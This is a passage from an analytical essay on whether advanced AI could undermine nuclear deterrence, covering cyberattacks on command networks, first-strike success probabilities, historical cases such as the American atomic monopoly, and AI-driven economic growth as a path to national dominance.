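A cyberattack that delayed the launch order by a few minutes could be valuable, because the attacker's warheads might reach silos and garrisons first. Such a delay would accomplish little against a submarine on patrol, which can retaliate hours or days later. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to assist a disarming strike than to replace one.

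Although a state can test an interceptor against its own missile or practise hunting its own submarines, it cannot safely rehearse an attack on a rival's real nuclear command network, because interfering with the network could look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to practise on a virtual or physical model, which would be only as accurate as its knowledge of one of the rival's best-protected secrets. It would probably also need lasting access to the real network, and the longer it stayed there, the more likely the rival would be to discover it. If the rival quietly repaired the flaw the attack relied on, the attacker might not find out until its missiles were in flight.

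AI might help an attacker infer more about a hidden network from limited evidence, but it also helps the defender find and repair flaws first. Nobody knows which side will gain more. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is incorporating AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command network, although AI in nuclear operations generally is not a current priority.

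### Retaliation without orders

Some states have prepared for the complete destruction of their leadership. British submarine commanders have procedures for judging whether a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. If they decide that it has, they open a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate. An attacker that killed the whole government and cut every link to the submarine would still risk retaliation, because it would not know what the letter said.

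The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy described it as triggering retaliation automatically if it determined that the national leadership was gone. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives a more specific account, in which the system monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach senior leaders, passed launch authority to the lower-level official operating it, who made the final decision.

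Both arrangements make attacking the command system much less useful. An attacker normally hopes that forces will do nothing if they receive no order. With a letter of last resort or Perimeter, losing contact is part of the evidence that it is time to retaliate.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could also make nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed rival more credible. A computer programmed to launch will do so even if its owner later changes their mind, much as Schelling's driver is more believable once the car is going too fast to stop. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and the general public about a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that intervene. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated the launch.

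The threat in their experiment came from an aggressor, not from a state deterring a first strike. A retaliator's threat is already fairly believable, so automation would probably add less to it. A survey about an imaginary crisis is also weak evidence of what a government would do in a real one. A government might suspect that the supposedly automatic system had an off switch, or did not exist. Still, a system that could retaliate after its leaders were dead would be useful to a state whose rival had much better AI. The rival's advantage in tracking and hacking would not stop the launch if the state had already delegated the decision to a machine.

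### The danger of faster responses

A state that fears a disarming strike can protect its ability to retaliate by planning to launch on warning, letting junior commanders fire, or automating the launch. Each option makes an attack riskier for the rival but strains a condition that Waltz thought stable deterrence required. Launch on warning breaks the condition that forces can survive without firing early on a possible false alarm. Delegation and automation make unauthorised or accidental use more likely.

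In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be wrong, and it was later traced to sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had a few minutes to think and the freedom to doubt the machine. Officers would have less of both in a force built to respond before an attacker with advanced AI could interfere.

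Cyberattacks make this worse. Suppose a state planning to launch on warning discovers an intruder in its warning network. It may no longer trust a report that no missiles are coming, and cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing a strike. An intruder that meant only to delay the state's response could instead provoke a launch. Perimeter was safer than a simple alarm in one respect, because it looked for signs of a nuclear attack as well as a break in communications.

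In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The agreement would rule out a fully automatic launch, but probably not a system like Perimeter as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, which leaves the launch decision to a human who may be junior, isolated and almost certain that the country is under attack.

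Pimpale warns that governments may start to rely more on launch on warning simply because they believe AI might weaken their deterrent, before anyone has built the interceptors or satellites they fear. Safer responses, such as building more submarines, hardening communications and hiding launchers better, take money and sometimes years, whereas a government can change its launch procedures almost immediately. The faster a rival's AI seems to be improving, the more tempting the dangerous responses become.

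## How certain an attacker would have to be

A disarming strike could combine better tracking, more accurate warheads, a cyberattack on the command network and defences against any missiles the other side still launched. Each part could be imperfect, but together they would have to stop nearly every warhead, because one modern warhead can destroy the centre of a city.

### The arithmetic of near-complete success

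Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons, each in a different place, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one whatever happens to the others. If that chance is 95 per cent, the attacker should expect 15 weapons to survive. The probability that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 300, or about one in five million.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Expected survivors out of 300 | Chance that none survives | Chance that at most one survives |
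|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 290,000 |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 96% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% | over 99.9% |

An attacker that wanted to be 99 per cent sure of destroying everything could afford to miss only about one weapon in 30,000.

The size of the rival's arsenal matters as much as the quality of the attack. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) considered an American strike on the roughly 20 long-range missiles that China then kept in silos. They calculated that if American intelligence had found every silo, ten submarine-launched missiles carrying several warheads each would have a 55 to 95 per cent chance of destroying them all. Against 300 silos, an attack equally likely to destroy each silo would have between a 1-in-8,000 and a 46 per cent chance of destroying them all. A country can therefore protect itself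 by adding targets, even if none is harder to destroy.

### When failures come together

The table assumes that each weapon survives or is destroyed independently of the others, which is unrealistic. Suppose that 60 of the 300 weapons are missiles on five submarines, 12 to each, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine. It would still miss three of the 60 missiles on average, but its chance of destroying all 60 would be 77 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if each missile were hidden separately. If it missed even one submarine, though, at least 12 missiles would survive. Some submarines could carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, so one that escaped would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

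In the extreme case, the whole attack depends on one thing, such as whether a program can tell real launchers from decoys. If the program has a 95 per cent chance of working, the strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the entire arsenal and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none of it. The expected number of survivors is still 15, but the chance of complete success has risen from one in five million. An attacker that relied on a single, very capable AI system to find its targets might be in roughly this position.

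The attacker would also find it hard to know that the figure was 95 per cent. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, explained why with dice. The average of 2,000 rolls of a die will almost certainly be close to the expected one, but a single roll of two dice can easily come up two or twelve. An attack with 2,000 warheads gives 2,000 trials of any error that varies randomly from warhead to warhead, but only one trial of an error they all share. For example, if the attacker's map puts a missile field 20 metres from its true position, every warhead aimed at that field will be off by 20 metres.

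Bunn and Tsipis analysed a Soviet attack on the 1,000 American Minuteman silos of the time, with two half-megaton warheads aimed at each. In their simplest calculation, which assumed perfectly reliable missiles, the attack destroyed 86 per cent of the silos. With a more realistic reliability of 75 per cent, it destroyed 72 per cent. They then made small changes against the attacker, one at a time. Accuracy 10 per cent worse than in tests reduced the result to 66 per cent, and silos 20 per cent harder than expected reduced it to 68 per cent. Dust and debris from one explosion can also damage warheads that arrive later, an effect called "fratricide". With all of these variations together, the attack destroyed only 45 per cent of the silos.

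Testing could not remove these doubts. A new American missile had typically undergone 25 to 30 flight tests when it entered service, and its warheads came down over a Pacific lagoon with some of the calmest air in the world. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that an attack planner must consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one.

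Missiles have become much more accurate since 1983, so the 45 per cent figure is out of date. More recent simulations of Russian attacks on American silos, in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, still left between about 100 and 205 missiles intact, even though they assumed that no Russian missile would malfunction and that there would be no fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables another. AI could improve an attacker's missile guidance and its models of the attack. It would have more trouble supplying evidence about a kind of attack that has never happened, and a systematic error in the model would affect every target at once.

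### What the prize would have to be worth

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for when a first strike would be worth the risk. Tan uses it as a contrast to a race for advanced AI. It has four quantities, all but the probability measured in the same units:

- *V* is the value to the attacker of a successful first strike.
- *π* is the probability of success, meaning that the strike neutralises the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate.
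- *D* is the cost to the attacker of the catastrophe that follows if the strike fails.
- *I* is the cost of mounting the attack, which the attacker pays in either case.

An attacker gains *V* with probability *π* and loses *D* with probability 1 − *π*, so its expected payoff is *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. If the rival can retaliate, waiting preserves the status quo, which Tan counts as zero. Setting the two payoffs equal and solving for *V* gives the threshold:

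*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

The attacker gains by striking only if the prize is worth more than *V*\*. Suppose that *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, so that the attacker would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as from the attack itself.

| Probability of success (*π*) | Value the prize must exceed (*V*\*) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19,200 |
| 0.50 | 1,020 |
| 0.74 | 365 |
| 0.95 | 63 |
| 0.99 | 20 |

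The first and third rows match the chance of destroying all 300 weapons when the attacker has an independent 99 or 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. At 99 per cent per weapon, the prize would have to be about 19 times as large as the loss from the catastrophe. Few things a state could win are worth that much. But the threshold falls quickly as success becomes more likely, and at *π* = 0.99 a prize worth a fiftieth of the potential loss is enough. Anyone who relies on the size of the disaster to deter an attack is therefore also relying on the attacker's doubts about success.

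Those doubts would be hard to dispel. Stanley Sienkiewicz, writing at Harvard, pointed out that analysts have to make assumptions about many unknowns to calculate anything, and that a political leader considering a real attack cannot necessarily make the same ones. Lalwani gave 80,000 Hours the example of officials telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would probably wonder whether the system was foolproof. Suppose the advisers put the chance of success at 99 per cent, but the president sees one chance in ten that a flaw in their method would reduce it to 50 per cent. The overall chance of success is then 94 per cent, and the threshold rises from 20 to 73.

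Fear of being attacked first can lower the threshold for attacking. Tan's formula treats waiting as safe, but in a severe crisis it may not be. If the attacker sees a 5 per cent chance that the rival will strike first and do 1,000 units of damage, waiting carries an expected loss of 50 units. At *π* = 0.95, the prize then needs to be worth only about 11 units, instead of 63, to justify an attack. A government that would never attack in peacetime might therefore do so in a crisis with the same weapons, although by then the rival would probably have dispersed its weapons, making success less likely.

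The formula also assumes that the attacker is neutral about risk and that a strike either succeeds completely or fails, so leaving one missile intact is as much a failure as leaving a hundred. Nuclear strategists have long disputed whether this simplification is reasonable.

### Two cities or twenty

Many academic strategists think, as Winter-Levy summarised their view, that a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would accomplish little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. They focus on whether a rival can cause *assured destruction*, a level of damage that no first strike could prevent. The competing school sees a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing 20, so it favours damage limitation, which has long been American policy.

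The assured-destruction school inherited its figures from McNamara, who in the early 1960s set the required level of damage at 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American analysts calculated that 200 one-megaton warheads would be enough. They counted mainly blast damage, and later work that included fires reduced the number to about 70. Forty such warheads would kill about a fifth of the US population. Glaser and Fetter point out that McNamara chose this level largely because more warheads would have done little further damage, not because anyone had found out how much destruction Soviet leaders would tolerate.

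They therefore set their own threshold for meaningful damage limitation as a range, from ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities to 40 megatons on American cities. The ten warheads could end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of American output. If each surviving weapon delivered one warhead to a city, a strike with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons would leave about 15, which is above the lower threshold. A 99 per cent chance would leave about three, which is below it.

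Passing that test would not make an attack attractive. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history", and that real leaders would see even one bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder. Glaser and Fetter accept this, and agree that the prospect of losing a single city is usually enough to stop a leader whose alternative is peace. But they think damage limitation matters once a leader already believes that the enemy may be about to launch everything. The leader must then choose between possibly suffering a first strike and certainly suffering a weakened second strike, which would do less damage.

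Glaser and Fetter nevertheless concluded that the United States should stop trying to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. They thought China could eventually protect its mobile missiles, and that the American effort would strain relations and give both governments reasons to fire early in a crisis.

In *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, an exchange of letters between Green, Long and colleagues (2017), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig objected that there is no threshold beyond which saving lives stops mattering, since any president would want to protect as much of the country as possible. Glaser and Fetter replied that people who survived into famine and disease would gain far less than people saved in today's United States. They argued that above some level of destruction, money spent on limiting damage would do more good elsewhere, and the competition would make war more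 likely. Kroenig is surely right that damage is a matter of degree, but that does not settle whether reducing it is worth a higher risk of war.

Brendan Green and Austin Long's argument seems more important for a state with an AI lead. Like Schelling, they treat a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. A state that could limit the damage to itself would come out of an all-out war as "a functioning, if brutalized, society", while its opponent would not, so it could push harder in a crisis. The capability would not need to be reliable, as long as the opponent believed that the state had some chance of limiting the damage and was therefore more willing to gamble.

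Glaser and Fetter accepted the logic but expected the effect to be small as long as the United States remained highly vulnerable. When they wrote, China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities. Its total arsenal has since grown to some 620 warheads, so the case for damage limitation against China is now weaker with existing technology. AI might strengthen it again. A state that could destroy 97 per cent of a rival's weapons would not have a dominance-type advantage, because the rival could still do it terrible harm, but the attacker might win more disputes that stopped short of war.

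Attackers also differ in how much harm they would accept. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments, and states already at war, might be more willing to lose a city or two. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, its author argues that such a state would need a smaller technological lead to be willing to strike. The author adds that automation could make leaders less protective of civilians, because the economy and the army would no longer depend on them. This is speculative, but it identifies a way AI could weaken deterrence without destroying any of the rival's missiles, by lowering the attacker's own estimate of *D*.

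### The American monopoly

The closest historical test of whether a state would use such an advantage is the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes it as the undisputed world power of the time, since the war had left Britain close to a financial crisis and the Soviet Union with an enormous task of rebuilding. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or use the bomb to stop it from building its own.

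The bombs were less decisive than they now seem. The United States had only a handful in 1946 and about 200 warheads in 1949, according to American Scientist. Bombers would have had to carry them to their targets. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes war plans that treated the bomb largely as a better way of doing what strategic bombing had done in the Second World War. Under Pincher, the 1946 plan, bombers would attack Soviet factories and transport from bases in Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for a possible invasion.

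In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not greatly weaken the people's will and might even strengthen it. Other studies found that Soviet armies could overrun much of Western Europe.

Some American officials nevertheless wanted to strike first. A board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 1947 that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence. It recommended that the United States prepare to use them before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs marked these passages for President Truman's attention and said the decision was political. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews,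 said publicly that the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview the same year, and the air force chief of staff removed him.

Truman rejected the idea, writing in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." According to CrimeReads, when officials told him about new and more powerful bombs in May 1948, he remarked that the stockpile was enough to wipe out a good part of the world, and that if Stalin could see one explode, there would be no question of another war. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not want to start another war and did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive attack.

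The episode shows that a government can hold a frightening advantage for years and not use it, even when senior officers and a member of its administration want to. It is weaker evidence about how a government would treat a decisive advantage. Truman had moral and political reasons for restraint, but attacking was also a poor gamble because, in Tan's terms, the probability of complete success was low. The case therefore cannot show which reason mattered more. It is also a single case that depended on one president's judgement.

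A later case partly fills this gap. Glaser and Fetter write that for decades, until shortly before 2016, the United States could have destroyed the vast majority of China's small long-range nuclear force. It never attacked, and the advantage gave it no control over China. However, Chinese missiles on mobile launchers could still hit Japan, Taiwan and Guam, and the United States had no pressing reason to attack. Neither case involved a leader who believed that waiting would bring permanent subordination, as some people expect from losing a race to superintelligence. Neither case offered a way to disarm the rival without killing huge numbers of people.

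### Windows of vulnerability

A window of vulnerability opens when one side gains a new capability faster than the other side can develop countermeasures. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this depends on how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage and how quickly threatened states adapt. Either very fast progress or a slow bureaucracy on the threatened side could open a window.

How long a window lasts depends on when the rival notices the threat, how long its response takes, and how long the leader needs to get from the first visible sign to a working capability. Suppose the leader takes three years to launch a network of tracking satellites and the rival notices after six months. If the rival can cover its roads and build decoys in a year, it will finish 18 months before the network is ready, and no window opens. If it can respond only by building a new class of submarine,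 which takes six years, the window will last three and a half years.

Better analysis of data the leader already collects would give it an advantage at once, and the rival might not notice, whereas it would see new satellites or drones. A rival that found out after a year and took six months to respond would have been exposed for 18 months, even if its response was only netting and decoys.

But a hidden advantage is of limited use. As Schelling argued, a threat works only if the victim understands it, so the leader would have to reveal its new capability to extract concessions, which would prompt the rival to start countermeasures. Pimpale describes the choice between secret and open preparation. A state that prepares in secret has to carry out the strike to benefit, and risks disaster if a spy discovers the plan or a missile gets through. A state that prepares openly might persuade its rival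 to give in without a war, but gives the rival time to respond. The leader can then respond in turn, and Green and Long warned against the "fallacy of the last move", the assumption that a countermeasure ends the contest.

The speed of AI progress matters most here. People who expect a decisive advantage usually imagine a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived slowly and in pieces. Had the United States acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. The essay still doubts that even a large technological lead could make a first strike certain enough to justify the risk. It expects the remaining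 uncertainty to give the weaker state time, which would help China, with its own AI industry, much more than Russia.

Winter-Levy also thinks some limits would remain even in a fast takeoff. Armed forces have to test a new technology, rewrite their doctrine and rehearse an attack with thousands of steps, all without alarming the rival. They rarely absorb new technology as quickly as engineers produce it. A laboratory breakthrough would therefore probably not lead to a disarming strike within weeks, although the threatened state's bureaucracy would slow its response too.

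Because a state cannot easily see improvements in a rival's analysis, it may also fear windows of vulnerability that do not exist. The phrase comes from such a scare. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a more accurate missile guidance system, and simple calculations suggested that it would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles. The idea dominated American strategic thinking for years and was the main justification for two new missiles, the MX and Trident II. By Bunn and Tsipis's estimate, Soviet planners could not have been confident of destroying much more than half of the silos, and the American submarines would have remained.

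## Economic growth as a route to dominance

A state with a large lead in AI might outgrow its rival rather than attack the rival's missiles. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative and tentative, argues that growth could bring a decisive strategic advantage without aggression or any breach of international norms. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised outgrew the rest.

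The argument runs from automated research to automated production, and from there to compounding growth.

### Automated research and automated production

The first step may be near, as over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies said in a July 2026 letter (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*).

Automating research would greatly increase the number of researchers, but progress also depends on how well they can divide the work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. If methods of dividing research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress should accelerate as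 the usual models predict. If the methods improve more slowly, progress might accelerate less, or settle at a faster but steady rate. Trammell notes that economists have barely studied which is more likely.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), by a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, gives an estimate of automated production that does not depend on new inventions. It assumes only that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and argues that such AI could also operate robots. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

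The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used the 2017 tables to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there are too few workers to staff many more factories. An automated economy could reinvest far more of its output.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
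|---|---|
| Nearly all output reinvested, 2017 production methods | About one year |
| Construction delays included | Well under two years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to two years |
| Starting from today's factories | Several years for the first doubling |

The last row matters most to a rival watching from abroad. Robots and machine tools would be scarce at first, and Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

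Some tasks might be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, so production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. This assumes that those workers could learn the remaining task, which is reasonable for assembly work but less so for work that requires rare skills.

### What the growth models predict

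Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, simulates AI's effect on economic growth in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys more computing power and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more tasks. The resulting digital workers raise output, and part of that output pays for more computing power. The model predicts growth at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent a year.

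In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can pass 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires AI to do 50 to 70 per cent of them. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold the economy back more. They then added investor uncertainty, AI developers who capture only part of the value they create, and workers who cannot switch tasks. Growth still reached 12 per cent a year with 40 per cent of tasks automated, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century.

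Potlogea and Ho do not trust the model's exact figures. Its default settings predict 23 per cent growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The settings also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project promised in total. Investors may be far too cautious, or the model may omit something that investors have taken into account. One known omission is the robots that software would need to replace workers in physical jobs. The model also treats the world as one economy, so it can show growth accelerating but not which country would pull ahead.

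Other forecasts vary widely. Potlogea and Ho cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years. RAND estimated from a simulation that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to the growth rate. Over 20 years, that would roughly double the size of an economy relative to a rival that got none of the benefit.

Anthropic's economists set out three scenarios for the American economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of September 2026. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), output in 2030 would be 1.6 per cent higher than without AI if AI did 4 per cent of tasks, 8.3 per cent higher if it did 12 per cent, and 32 per cent higher if it did nearly a third.

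Even the extreme scenario would not change the strategic balance by 2030. If the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's, adding 32 per cent would make it about 20 times the size, assuming Russia gained nothing. Dominance would require such growth to continue well into the 2030s while the rival remained behind.

### How a lead compounds

Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one grows at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent. Each year the ratio of the first economy to the second increases by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. After ten years the first economy is about ten times as large as the second, and after 30 years about a thousand times as large.

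The thousandfold gap depends on the slower country failing to adopt the technology for three decades. If that country grows at 3 per cent for a few years and then matches the leader's rate, the ratio between the two economies stops rising.

| Follower's delay | Size ratio if the leader grows 30 per cent a year | Size ratio if the leader doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 28 |
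| 10 years | 10 | 760 |

A researcher at Coefficient Giving compares such a delay to the gap between cyclists in the Tour de France, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance as the riders start downhill. A two-year delay would matter little at today's growth rates but a great deal in an economy that doubled every year.

Forethought's argument holds even if the follower does not start late. If a country can turn output into more workers, and more workers into more output, its growth rate may rise with its size. The essay illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *k* is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units of output and the other with 40, and *k* is 0.001. They initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year.

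| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Under this equation, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite in the seventeenth year, which is impossible, so the equation can apply only until physical limits slow growth.

In Binder's model, by contrast, an automated economy that grows by copying its own machines doubles every year whatever its size, so a bigger country would keep its share of world output but not increase it. A larger economy would grow faster mainly if it also invented more, and to increase its share it would then have to keep those inventions to itself.

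Another objection Forethought considers is that countries that trade grow as one unit. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, tried to pull away alone, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to start with. But Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, a ratio of 25 to 75 would become 200 to 75, giving the United States just over 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

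No country can make everything it needs, however. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an abrupt end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Forethought thinks a leader could reduce the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually, and that it would accept a short setback if its economy were doubling every year. Members of a winning bloc might also fear that some of them would later cut off trade with the rest, although a shared ideology could hold the bloc together.

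### Invention and diffusion

Forethought is least sure about diffusion, the spread of a technology to those who did not invent it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that absorbing general technologies often mattered more than inventing them. He told The Wire China that invention is the first breakthrough, innovation is the first practical application, and diffusion is the spread through a population of users. He argues that political leaders pay too much attention to breakthroughs. On this view, a country with slightly worse AI could overtake the leader by using AI in more factories and offices.

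The spread of technology between countries would also help followers catch up. Forethought notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods that American companies had developed. AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would therefore compete to sell AI services abroad, for example to German manufacturers, who would use them to build robots in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but only by giving up a great deal of income. Forethought thinks a ban is most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports, or if a small group seized power and aimed at world dominance.

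A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, while the leader's progress would be faster. This is a serious point if the leader's economy doubles every few months, but a weaker one if doubling takes a year or more, since a follower with a stolen design could start building almost as soon as the leader did. Binder calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. A few years may matter little to whether the explosion happens, but they would be decisive for which country came out ahead.

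Recent evidence supports Ding's emphasis but does not show who will benefit. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, as saying that AI would have no economic impact if nobody used it. A 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that one in five American workers now gives AI work that they once gave to a colleague or contractor.

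CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese. China still had more users, about 150 million to America's 58 million, because its population is larger. These surveys mostly measure software use, so they are weak evidence about which country would automate its factories first. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

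### Rich states and poor nuclear rivals

Even if a country gained most of the world's output, it might not be able to make a nuclear-armed rival obey. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet have little ability to make it do anything it strongly opposes. The United States faces the same limit with Russia, despite a fifteenfold economic advantage.

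Both figures are approximate. North Korea publishes no reliable accounts, so any estimate of its output is rough. The United States and South Korea have around 16 times its population, so a thousandfold lead implies that they produce about 60 times as much per person, which is plausible given how poor North Korea is. The Russian figure is at the high end of what market exchange rates give. Adjusting for Russia's lower prices would make the gap much smaller and would better reflect how many soldiers and shells each country can pay for.

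In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon concludes that even massive AI-driven growth would give a state no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, in the sense of being able to take its territory. Before nuclear weapons, a state as small as North Korea would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon compares earlier conflicts to wrestling matches, and contests of resolve between nuclear powers to auctions.

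North Korea is an imperfect test of this claim. As Fearon notes, Seoul is close enough to the border for conventional missiles to do it terrible damage, so attacking North Korea would be dangerous even if it had no nuclear weapons. But the case does show that a thousandfold lead does not produce obedience by itself. Winter-Levy adds that the United States lost to the Taliban, who had no nuclear weapons, despite its overwhelming technological superiority.

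The comparison is also limited evidence against the growth argument, because the United States has spent only a little of its much greater wealth on overcoming North Korea's arsenal. A state with a thousandfold lead in wealth and much better science might choose to spend far more.

### What extreme wealth could buy

*New weapons.* Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon and to need few soldiers to use them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a forecast that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. More drones and shells would help a state win a conventional war, but the loser could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Interceptors could change that, so the argument from new weapons still depends on disarming the rival or blocking its retaliation.

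Extreme wealth does make missile defence easier. If stopping a missile costs several hundred times as much as building one, as the American estimates for Golden Dome suggest, a fifteenfold economic lead is far too small, but a thousandfold lead could in principle pay for the shield. If the American economy grew by 30 per cent a year and Russia's by 3 per cent, the United States would need about 18 years to turn its fifteenfold lead into a thousandfold one. If the American economy doubled every year, it would need a little over six. Russia could use that time to find ways of delivering warheads that avoid the shield.

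Turning money into a working military system also takes time. Fearon points out that people would still disagree about many of the thousands of decisions needed to produce and deploy a new weapon, although full automation would remove some of the resulting delays.

*Space resources.* Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Forethought argues that a country with a temporary lead could claim most of the rest, along with the materials of the solar system. Its lead in knowledge would eventually disappear as it reached the limits of technology and others caught up, but its lead in resources would be permanent. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the resources.

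A leader that grew by expanding into space would not need to disarm its rival, and nuclear deterrence would do little to stop it, because few governments would risk their cities over solar collectors orbiting the sun. The rival's territory would remain as safe as before, unless the leader also used its position in space to track the rival's launchers or intercept its missiles, which would again be an attempt to escape retaliation.

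*Control of supplies.* A dominant economy could refuse to sell its rival chips, machines or AI services. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. In Schelling's terms, a supply cut-off is a use of the power to hurt, since the rival must still decide whether to give in. It might win concessions on trade or on secondary matters, but North Korea's government has survived decades of sanctions without giving up its nuclear weapons. A cut-off would work best against a country that depended heavily on imports, though a country that expected one would have a strong reason to build its own supplies.

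A cut-off severe enough to threaten the rival's government would also make the rival's nuclear threats believable. The leader would have to ease the pressure, accept the risk of nuclear war, or first find a way to disarm the rival.

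## Persuasion, planning and cyber operations as a route to dominance

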